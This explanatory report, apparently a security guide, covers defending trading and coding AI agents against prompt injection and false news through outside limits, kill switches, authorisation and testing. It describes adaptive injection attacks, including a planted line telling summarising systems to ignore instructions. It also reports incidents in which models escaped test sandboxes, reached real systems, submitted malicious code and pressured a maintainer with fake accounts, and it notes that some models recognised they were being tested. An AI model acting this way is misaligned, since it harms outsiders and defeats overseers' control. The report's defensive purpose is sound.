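|---|---|---|
| Agent connected directly to execution | 36 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| Rules checked in the agent's own software | 20 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| Separate authorisation | 0 of 36 | 8 of 8 |

The second version caught excessive amounts, forbidden assets, expired permissions and missing approvals. It let through outdated rules, injected overrides, repeated orders, and changes to the recipient or payment route after the check.

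The test is very small, and it repeats the same nine kinds of attack and two kinds of valid transaction in four areas of finance, only one of which is investment. It used no language model. The second version, which Gong and colleagues call "prompt policy", is a program they wrote to stand in for a model with rules in its prompt, so its 20 failures don't measure how often a real model breaks such rules. They also built the system under test, and they say results of exactly zero or 100% are expected when a mechanism is either mandatory or missing. The result shows that the code does what its design requires. The eight valid transactions are too few to show much about how often the system would block legitimate trades. Even if they were a random sample, they would be compatible with a rate of 31%. The test also didn't include stolen keys, many simultaneous orders or an attacker inside the authorising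 software.

### A permitted action based on a false fact

The false story about the arrest of Halden's chief executive could still cause a sale under either design. Under CaMeL, the plan might be to check the news on Halden and sell if its chief executive has been arrested. The quarantined model reads the false headline and returns "yes", and the program follows the plan and sells. Under Gong and colleagues' design, the proposal to sell 300 Halden shares names the right account and an allowed share, so the code signs it, the hash matches, and the order goes through.

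A false belief can also produce several valid orders. Ren and colleagues give a fictional example in which an altered headline about an upgrade of the chipmaker Nvidia enters an agent's memory on the first day. The agent buys 2,000 shares on the third day and 1,000 more on the fifth. Each order could have its own valid token, and the second need not mention the headline.

Garby and colleagues regard this as a limit of the whole approach. The payment file that defeated RANDORI was also used in one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation, and CaMeL's developers had excluded that attack from the threats they meant to stop. The user had asked the agent to act on the file's contents, and tracking shows where the file came from but not whether it is correct.

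The investor's agent exists to trade on news from the open web, so strict tracking would defeat its purpose if it blocked every order that depends on such news. The labels are more useful for deciding how much checking an order needs. An order that rests only on the broker's own records could go straight to authorisation, while one that depends on an unconfirmed story would wait for a second source. Gong and colleagues' authorising code already takes a record of input quality into account, so such a rule could be added there, but none of their 36 attacks involved false news. If the second source also confirms a false story, the order would be treated as valid, and only its size would limit the loss.

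## Setting trading limits and a kill switch outside the model

Once a false story has passed every check on its source, the investor's loss depends mainly on how much the agent can trade and how quickly someone can stop it. Trading firms had to limit automated trading and be able to stop it quickly long before language models, because ordinary software can also send unintended orders.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

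On 1 August 2012, a fault in the order router of Knight Capital, an American broker, cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to an update that a technician had failed to copy to one of eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the server that missed the update, the setting still activated that function.

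The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It should have stopped once the customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that tracked this and had not retested the function. On the day, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. Knight accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and sold short $3.15 billion in others. It lost roughly $10 million for every minute the router kept running.

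Knight had limits, but they did not block these orders. The account where the unwanted shares began to accumulate had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it when orders went out. The main monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades, did not display the limits, and fell behind when volume was high. A price cap did not apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Starting an hour and a half before the opening, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails about an error involving the old function. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts.

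Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

### The checks an order should pass

The investor with the trading agent can avoid Knight's mistake by putting the limits in a gateway, a small program that every order must pass through. The gateway, not the agent, holds the broker's access key. It should run where the agent cannot edit its settings and reject all orders whenever it cannot reach the broker's records. The settings below are examples for the account with $20,000 of buying power.

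| Check | Example setting | Where it runs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price band | Within 2% of the latest price, which must be less than a minute old | Gateway, with the broker's prices | A market price that is itself wrong |
| Order size | $2,000 per order | Gateway | Many small orders |
| Daily total | $4,000 of purchases and sales | Gateway | A campaign that lasts several days |
| Total position | $8,000 in one company | Gateway, with the broker's record of holdings and open orders | Bad purchases spread over many companies |
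| Order rate | Five orders an hour | Gateway | One large order |
| Duplicate orders | No identical order within ten minutes | Gateway, and the broker if it rejects repeated order numbers | A repeat with a slightly different amount |
| Loss limit | No new orders after a loss of $600 in a day | A separate program that reads the account's value from the broker | Further falls in shares the account already holds |
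| Permitted instruments | Shares of 100 large companies, with no borrowing or options | The broker's account settings where possible, otherwise the gateway | A false story about a permitted company |

The price band works only if the gateway converts market orders into limit orders, since a market order accepts any price. The duplicate check has to compare order contents as well as order numbers, because an agent that resends an order may give it a new number.

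A position limit must count orders that have not yet executed, which Knight's position limits did not do. Suppose the account holds 300 Halden shares at $20, an order for 50 more is waiting, and the agent asks for another 75:

position = held + waiting + new = 300 + 50 + 75 = 425 shares, or $8,500

The gateway rejects the order. If it had ignored the waiting order, it would have counted $7,500 and let the order through.

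Options need a different calculation because an option's price can be far smaller than the possible loss. Wang and Saxena describe a pair of options that brings in $100 and can lose at most $400. If the agent leaves out one of them, the possible loss rises to $9,900. Ordinary limits on order value can fail to block such an order, so software has to calculate the largest possible loss on the whole position before the order goes out. An investor who does not want to build that should keep options switched off at the broker.

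An instruction in the agent's prompt such as "never trade more than $4,000 a day" is just text that the model will probably follow on most days, not an enforced limit. Planted text can override it, as in Na and colleagues' attack that claimed the authority to suspend risk controls. The model can also break the rule while trying to follow it, if it overlooks an earlier order or reads a false balance. The gateway avoids these problems because it only adds up the orders it has passed.

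Published trading agents mostly leave their limits to the model. FARSIGHT, by Wang and Saxena, assesses 15 academic designs, and none of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model's answer. Seven of the designs have released code, and none of it enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. A stop-loss sells a holding once its price has fallen to a set level. In TradingAgents, the most widely used design, the model fills in the stop-loss as a field in its report. QuantAgent's code contains neither the stop-loss nor the risk-monitoring agent that its paper describes. These are research prototypes, and none of them includes code that sends orders to a broker, so the missing limits do no harm until someone connects one to an account. That person has to add the limits. A halt that waited for the model would come late, since TradingAgents took more than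 four minutes to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration.

### What American and European rules require

American brokers have had to run many of these checks since 2011. The market access rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or similar system, or that give others such access. They must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, fall outside price or size limits, appear to be duplicates, or involve securities the customer may not trade. The broker must control the financial checks itself and cannot delegate them to the customer. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight settled the first enforcement action under the rule for $12 million, according to the SEC (2013).

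The EU equivalent is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually known as RTS 6, which applies to investment firms that engage in algorithmic trading. Its chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires price bands, maximum order values and volumes, and a limit on the number of messages a firm sends. Firms must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders.

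After a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, European supervisors reviewed how firms apply these checks and found the practice uneven. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's financial markets regulator, sets out what supervisors should expect:

- Firms need hard blocks that a trader cannot override, even by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. ESMA also recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower level.
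- When software splits an order, the firm must compare the running total of the parts with the original. That check would have exposed Knight's fault.
- Human approval does not take a system outside the rules if an algorithm chose the timing, price or quantity. A tool that only suggests opportunities is exempt, as long as the execution is not algorithmic.
- A firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains fully responsible for it, and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.
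- Firms should take the risks of trading signals from generative AI into account when they set their limits.

The briefing is guidance and does not bind firms.

A retail customer who connects an outside agent is neither a broker nor an investment firm, so neither set of rules requires them to set limits or have a kill switch. The American rule still covers the firm that sends the order to the exchange, but its financial checks are meant to limit that firm's own exposure. A $16,000 order from an account with $20,000 in cash puts the broker at little risk, so it could pass these checks however bad the reason for it.

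The European position is less clear. When a firm executes orders generated by another market participant's algorithm, ESMA holds the executing firm responsible if it is the only investment firm of the two. That reading might make a broker responsible for its customers' agents, but ESMA's briefing does not mention such agents.

Robinhood tells customers that agents' strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time" and leaves customers to do the monitoring. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe* (2026) reports that in June seven Democratic members of the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about agentic trading products. One of their concerns is that many agents trained on similar data could make the same trade at once.

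### One headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena tested that concern in a simulated market. They first gave three models from 2026 (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) 300 shares and asked what to do in 108 market situations, three times each. Half of the situations included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole holding.

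In the simulation, hundreds of agents follow these recorded answers. Each holds 300 shares of one stock, worth $100 a share, decides once every four minutes, and sells everything in a single order. Other simulated traders, who know what the stock is worth, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price falls below $100. Wang and Saxena count a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

When 100 agents followed DeepSeek's answers, the headline caused a crash in 2% of runs. This rose to 92% with 200 agents and 100% with 300 or more. The other two models gave similar results. With 400 agents, the price fell about 9.6% and recovered within minutes, and the agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings.

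The speed of the selling matters as much as the amount. Together, the 400 agents hold 120,000 shares. When a single seller in the simulation sold that many over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price fell by only 2.6%. This is close to what the buyers' rule implies, since they buy 200 shares a second once the price is 200 ÷ 80 = $2.50 too low. The headline reaches 14 in 15 agents, which sell about 112,000 shares in four minutes, or 467 a second. At that rate, the same calculation gives a fall of $5.80, but the simulated fall was larger, partly because each order moved the price further as the market became more volatile.

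American exchanges pause trading in a large stock when its price moves too fast, under a mechanism called Limit Up-Limit Down. In the simulated version, the price cannot move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and if it stays at that boundary for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The headline never triggered a pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the average fell along with the price. Suppose the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The five-minute average is then

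(1 × $100 + 4 × $96) ÷ 5 = $96.80

and the boundary is 5% lower, at $91.96. The stock has lost 8% without reaching it. A sudden drop would have reached the boundary at about $95.

Wang and Saxena then added controls outside the model. A fast halt freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. Hard limits cap each holding at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. Corroboration lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The table shows the average largest price fall when 400 agents follow DeepSeek's answers. In the last two columns, there is no headline and the price falls because another trader is selling.

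| Control | False headline | Large seller | Very large, fast seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Corroboration only | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast halt only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Fast halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

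Corroboration has no effect in the last two columns because the agents there are reacting to the falling price. With hard limits alone, the price still crashed in 6% of headline runs because the agents sold before they had lost anything. The fast halt worked best, but it also interrupts ordinary trading. In an hour without a shock, it stopped trading an average of 0.6 times among 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times among 400 Gemini agents, because the agents' own trades moved the price enough to trigger it.

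In the simulation, a halt did not trap owners in a stock that was falling for good reason. When the true value dropped by 8%, agents without controls drove the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who simply held. With the fast halt and hard limits, the price finished within 0.1% of the new value.

These results depend on a simple market with one thinly traded stock. Replacing the recorded answers with live ones from Luna made no difference, as 200 agents still caused a crash in nine runs out of ten. The agents' shared timing matters much more. When each agent traded on its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 did so in 97%. The number of agents needed to cause a crash rises in proportion to the market's depth. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused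 a crash every time, and Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts.

That comparison makes the danger look closer than it is. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the same stock, while the average agentic account at Robinhood contains roughly $1,700. Together, the 1,500 agents hold $45 million, about 18% of all the money in Robinhood's agentic accounts, and such a large share is unlikely to be invested in one large company. A small company's stock is a more realistic target, since 300 agents with $9 million in total were enough in the original market.

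### What a cap saves and what it costs

Suppose a false report of a takeover leads the investor's agent to order $16,000 of Halden shares, and the price drops 10% after the company denies the report. Without a limit, the investor loses $1,600. With a daily limit of $4,000, the gateway rejects the order. The agent may try again with smaller orders, but it can buy no more than $4,000 of shares that day, so the loss is at most $400.

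The cap also applies when the story is true. If a genuine report earns the agent 2% on average, the amounts are:

| | No cap | $4,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, false report | −$1,600 | −$400 |
| One agent, true report | +$320 | +$80 |
| 1,000 agents, false report | −$1.6 million | −$400,000 |
| 1,000 agents, true report | +$320,000 | +$80,000 |

For one agent, the cap saves $1,200 on a false report and gives up $240 on a true one. If q is the share of such orders that rest on false reports, the cap pays for itself when

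1,200q > 240(1 − q), or q > 1/6

One false report in six is a high rate, so an investor whose agent earns 2% on each genuine story would earn less with the cap in an ordinary year. But 2% is a generous estimate. At 0.2%, the break-even rate drops to about one in 50, and if the agent's trades earn nothing on average, the cap costs nothing. None of the 91 runs on Wang's benchmark showed significant skill, which suggests that most investors would give up little. The cap also rules out the largest losses, and an investor with only $20,000 may accept a lower average return for that.

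The figures for 1,000 agents assume the price moves 10% however much the agents buy. If their own orders caused the rise that later reversed, smaller orders would have caused a smaller rise. With a quarter of the buying, the price might reverse by 2.5% instead of 10%, and the combined loss would be 1,000 × $4,000 × 2.5% = $100,000, a sixteenth of the original loss. One investor's cap barely affects the price, so this additional saving requires most of the agents to have caps. A broker could arrange this for all its customers.

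### Stopping an agent safely

A kill switch should first block new orders and then cancel the ones that are waiting. If it cancelled first, the agent could replace each order as soon as it was cancelled. The switch needs its own access to the broker, because revoking a key it shared with the agent would also prevent the cancellations. Some orders will execute before the cancellation arrives, so the software should keep checking until the broker reports every order as cancelled or filled. A customer whose broker offers a one-tap disconnect should find out beforehand whether it cancels waiting orders or only blocks new ones.

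A kill switch that cancels every order can remove protection, such as a standing order to sell a share if it falls to a certain price. RTS 6 requires a switch that can cancel "any or all" orders, which allows a firm to keep some. The investor should decide in advance which orders to keep.

Open positions are harder to deal with, because selling everything can make a fall in price worse. When Wang and Saxena gave their simulated agents a stop-loss at 3%, the stock lost more than half its value in 400 of 450 runs, as early sales triggered other agents' stop-losses. They therefore recommend that a breached loss limit should stop the agent from trading but leave its holdings alone. A single investor's sales would not move the price of a large stock, but selling during a hoax would still lock in a loss that might disappear within minutes. For ordinary shares bought with cash, the default should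 be to hold until a person has reviewed the situation. Positions bought with borrowed money, short sales and some options can lose more than the account contains, so they need a written plan for reducing them and someone who can carry it out at short notice.

The kill switch should work even when nobody is watching. Reaching the loss limit, a burst of orders or a mismatch with the broker's records can trigger it automatically, and the investor should also be able to trigger it from a phone. In a firm, the staff who can stop an algorithm should include someone independent of the trader who runs it. ESMA does not count the head of the trading desk as independent, and it considers that an IT department lacks the authority to challenge a trader. European firms must be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires them to test these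 arrangements every year.

Restarting the agent should require a person, except after a brief pause for a sharp price move. The fast halt in the simulation lifts after ten minutes, which is reasonable for a control that may trigger more than once in a calm hour. After a breached loss limit, an unexplained order or a manual stop, the agent should not be able to switch itself back on. Before restarting it, a person should compare its positions with the broker's, find out why it stopped, and remove any false story from its memory. Otherwise the agent may place the same order again as soon as the day's total resets.

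## Testing a system before release and after every change

Limits outside the model cap the damage a bad decision can do. Testing is a way to estimate how often an agent makes such decisions, and to check whether the limits work before money or customers' data depends on them.

A test plan has five steps. The team defines the outcome that must not happen, measures how well the system does its ordinary work, runs known attacks, lets attackers adapt to the defences, and repeats the tests after every change of model, prompt, tool or vendor version.

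### Defining the forbidden outcome

The forbidden outcome should be an event that ordinary code can detect. "The agent is fooled" is too vague. For the coding agent, the event could be a planted token leaving the test machine. For the trading agent, it could be a sell order reaching a simulated broker when the only bad news about the company is false.

The public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine code with a model's judgement. Contestants planted text that had to make an agent take a harmful action and hide it from its user. Code checked the agent's tool calls for the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the final answer revealed any sign of it. Most of the 41 scenarios used both checks.

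Models are unreliable judges when they work alone. In *TraderBench*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) had different models score the same GPT-5.2 answers. On questions that required looking up financial facts, Gemini 3 Flash gave the answers 78.2 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them 49.4. Trading scores calculated from the account's results differed by only 0.3 points. Wang and Saxena had a model rate published trading designs alongside two human experts, and it disagreed with them on 53% of the ratings. A team should therefore use a model as judge only where code cannot measure the outcome, and have a person check a sample of its verdicts.

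### Three numbers to report together

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden outcome. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Contestants in the competition made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was 3.2% per attempt, or 12.8% per submission.

An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without two others: the false-positive rate and the share of ordinary tasks that the system completes correctly. Invented results for three versions of the coding agent might look like this:

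| Version | Attack success rate | False-positive rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 6% | 0% | 82% |
| Moderate filter | 2% | 2% | 80% |
| Strict filter | 0.5% | 30% | 41% |

The strict filter looks best in the first column, but developers would probably switch it off within a week. If an agent reads 500 harmless documents a day, even the moderate filter would interrupt it about ten times a day. CaMeL's strict mode has a similar drawback.

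### From stored attacks to attackers who adapt

Much of this testing derives from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues that researchers later used to test CaMeL. It measures how many tasks an agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. The benchmark is meant to be extended with new attacks, but many teams have run only the ones already in it.

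Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed how misleading that can be. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. Their automated attacks worked in a loop. A program proposed several attack texts, ran them against the defence, kept the most promising and used the results to write the next batch. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Three of them had been tested on AgentDojo:

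| Defence | How it works | AgentDojo's own attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it | About 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | About 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

One attack on prompt sandwiching described the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. Repeating the task didn't stop the attack, because the agent was still trying to do the user's task.

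Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call must have come from the planted text. The search program beat MELON 76% of the time without being given a description of how MELON worked. When given one, it added a line telling any system that was only summarising the text to ignore the instructions, and its success rate rose to 95%. Testing a defence without telling the attackers how it works can therefore overstate the defence's strength.

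Filters did little better, as the adaptive attack got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, so a detector that blocked them would also block real notes. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

They also held a contest with more than 500 participants. Together, the contestants broke every scenario in a selected group, while the search program broke 69% of them. The comparison favours the contestants because it pools the efforts of hundreds of people. The study also doesn't measure how much work a break requires, because its attackers had large computing resources. A small company can't match those resources, but it can follow the advice to spend time trying to break its own defence, with full knowledge of the design.

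### What current models score

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people attacked 13 models, and every model failed sometimes. Attacks succeeded between 0.5% of the time, against Claude Opus 4.5, and 8.5%, against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, which real attackers often don't. But these rates also include many attempts by beginners. When Gray Swan, which ran the competition, tested Opus 4.5 with selected strong attacks, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

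Gray Swan had held six rounds of the competition by August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a newer three-week contest with prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. The newer contest's results will be more useful to buyers because they reflect the harness and its safeguards as well as the model.

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The table combines figures reported by The Decoder and VentureBeat with Opus 5's results from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The OpenAI figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

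| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 and 200 | 17.8% and 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
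| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | Not reported | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Average per attempt | 2.87% |

Newer models do better on these tests, but the rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the companies. The two OpenAI models failed far less often when the attack came directly from the user (0.05% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.01% for GPT-6 Sol), but those figures are not relevant to a buyer whose agent reads web pages. Results also depend heavily on the task. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one environment and failed most of the time in another.

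The security vendor PromptArmor tests models on longer business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. Its page *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor benefits commercially from such findings, but its tasks resemble the investor's more closely than those in most other tests do.

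### How many attempts are enough

If the software company runs 60 independent attacks against its coding agent and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for the canary test. Bringing that limit below 1% takes about 300 attempts if none succeeds, and about 475 if one does. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks it will face.

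A rate of 1% sounds low, but attackers can try again. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent. The results for Opus 4.5 show this when compared with what independent attempts would produce from the same starting rate:

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
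| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The first few attempts succeed in an easy scenario, but 100 attempts may all fail for the same reason in a hard one.

This dependence helps the defender in the table, but it makes a tester's results less informative. Suppose the 60 attacks were really six templates, each run ten times with different names filled in. If a template doesn't work on this agent, its tenth run reveals little that the first did not. A common approximation for the number of independent trials is

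effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the number of runs, m is the number of runs per template, and r is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same template. With r = 0.5, the 60 runs are worth 60 ÷ 5.5, or about 11 trials, and the upper limit on the success rate rises from 4.9% to about 24%. If r is 1, there are only six trials and the limit is 39%.

Repeating a template is worthwhile because the model's answers vary, but a report should give both the number of templates and the number of runs. The templates should differ in their goal, their wording and where the text appears. Even templates that differ in these ways may share an underlying idea. For example, Dziemian and colleagues found general strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

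### Injecting faults into a trading agent

A trading agent needs tests for mistakes as well as attacks. One such test is fault injection, which means deliberately giving a system wrong, late or missing data. The tester places a small program between the agent and its data sources. The program replays a recorded trading day, changing one thing and passing everything else through. The tester then compares the agent's orders with those from an unchanged replay.

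| Data | Fault to inject | Forbidden outcome | Harmless case for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | A false arrest story among ordinary headlines | A sale before a second source confirms the story | A true story, which the second source confirms |
| Prices | A price ten times too high, or one that has not changed for an hour | An order based on that price | A real fall of 5% |
| Memory | An invented past trade | An order based on shares the account does not hold | A real past trade |
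| Order confirmation | The broker fills the order, but the reply never arrives | More shares than the investor asked for | A confirmation that arrives ten seconds late |

The last column gives the false-positive rate. A system that ignores all news would pass the first test but fail its comparison case. The false story should carry no warning label, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted labelled fakes but was misled by nearly half of the fakes blended into the feed.

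The missing-confirmation test checks for the fault behind the eight duplicate orders described earlier. The simulated broker must execute the order and then withhold the confirmation. If it returns an error without executing the order, the agent is right to resend it, and the test can't expose the fault. The tester should count orders in the broker's records, because the agent's log may be wrong. Running the test with the gateway's limits on and again with them off shows whether the agent avoided sending duplicates or the gateway blocked them.

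Yan and colleagues tested their trading agents one fault at a time, and their news experiment shows that the measured harm depends on the baseline. An agent earned 7.8% in a month without news, 11.6% with genuine news, and 5.3% when the researchers inserted fake news. The fake news therefore lowered the return by 2.5 percentage points compared with no news, but by 6.3 points compared with genuine news. The second comparison isolates the effect of the fake news, because the agent has a news feed in both cases. As in a backtest, testers also need to run each condition several times.

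In another experiment, Yan and colleagues gave the agent a compromised MCP server that worked normally until a chosen date and then supplied false prices and matching social media posts. The agent bought heavily during a fake crash and sold everything the next day during a fake recovery. A test that ended before that date would have shown nothing wrong, so a clean result for an outside tool applies only to the period tested.

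*TraderBench* measures a narrower kind of robustness, along with financial knowledge, reasoning and options trading. In its cryptocurrency section, an agent trades on historical prices under four conditions: the original data, random noise, false breakouts and altered trends, and false signals aimed at common trading rules. The score combines total return (35%), the Sharpe ratio (30%), the share of winning trades (20%) and a penalty for drawdown (15%). The benchmark doesn't test false news, memory or lost confirmations.

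Of the 12 models tested, seven scored between 32 and 34 out of 100 in all four conditions. Yuan and colleagues call this "robustness through inaction", because they probably traded little or just held what they had. Gemma 3 27B had the best overall cryptocurrency score, 51.7, but that average doesn't show its fall from 62.7 on clean prices to 34.2 on noisy ones. In the options section, models usually chose a sensible strategy, but most miscalculated how its value would react to price changes, even without an attacker and with a pricing tool available.

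Passing such tests doesn't make an agent a good trader. *AI-Trader* (2025) evaluated agents in live markets without injecting faults, and most had poor returns and weak risk management.

### Keeping the test away from real systems

An agent in a security test may do what the test is designed to detect, so the agent must not be able to reach anyone else's systems. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the model's cyber safeguards. According to the institute's October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

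The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model did not attack less often, although it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Telling a model not to harm outsiders therefore cannot replace blocking the connection. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real work.

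Other tests reached the internet by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases, then searched about 481 million.

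Correct configuration may not be enough either. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes an earlier disclosure by OpenAI that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The software company should test its agent on a disposable machine with no route to the internet, using local copies of the issue tracker and package registry. All credentials should be fake. The trading agent needs a simulated broker, and the investor's real access key should not be on the test machine. Before each run, a script on that machine should try to contact an outside address, and the run should start only if the attempt fails. A separate program should watch for outgoing connections during the run and stop the machine if it detects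 one.

### Repeating the tests after a change

A new model can be safer in one respect and less safe in another. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. But it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, and it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the agent tests. A customer who looked only at the injection results would have missed these weaknesses.

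Regression tests are stored tests that a team reruns to check whether a change has broken something. Every attack that succeeds should become one, with a few reworded versions to check that the fix blocks more than the exact text. The set should also include ordinary tasks and every injected fault. The team should rerun the tests after changing a prompt or a tool's description too, because the model reads both. Where the vendor allows it, the team should pin the model to one version. Otherwise it should run a short set of tests every night, because the vendor may update the model without notice.

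A small set of test attacks reliably catches only large changes in the attack success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%, a team needs about 770 independent attempts on each version. Rerunning fifty stored attacks can reveal that an old flaw has returned, but it can't establish that a new model is as safe as the old one. A new model or a tool with new permissions therefore calls for another round of adaptive attacks.

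### Where proof can replace sampling

Language models have to be tested by sampling because nobody can specify their behaviour completely. The ordinary code around a model can be specified exactly, and some of it can be proved correct for every possible input.

Consider the investor's daily limit of $4,000. The gateway starts the day with a total of zero. It accepts an order of value v only if

total + v ≤ $4,000

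and then adds v to the total. The total is within the limit at the start, and no accepted order can take it over, so it never exceeds the limit, whatever the model produces. A proof checker, which is a program that verifies each step of a proof, can confirm this argument for the gateway's actual code.

Writing such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem. In some cases, Claude first found and fixed bugs. One result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

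One condition of that result is that the program is single-threaded, meaning it does one thing at a time. If the investor's gateway handled two $1,000 orders at once, it could check both against a total of $3,000 and approve them, bringing the day's trades to $5,000. A proof for one order at a time would still be correct, but it would not apply to this gateway. A proof also can't show that the team chose the right rule. Even if the code is proved to enforce a position limit, the account can still buy too much if that limit ignores waiting orders.

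Proof is best suited to small pieces of code that everything else depends on, such as the gateway, the credential broker and the check that compares an order with its approval. The model's choice of which share to buy still has to be tested by sampling.

### A release rule

The team should write its release rule before it sees any results. For the coding agent, it might read:

1. Code outside the model blocks every release that lacks a person's approval, and no test gets past it.
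2. None of 300 attacks, each from a different template, extracts the planted token.
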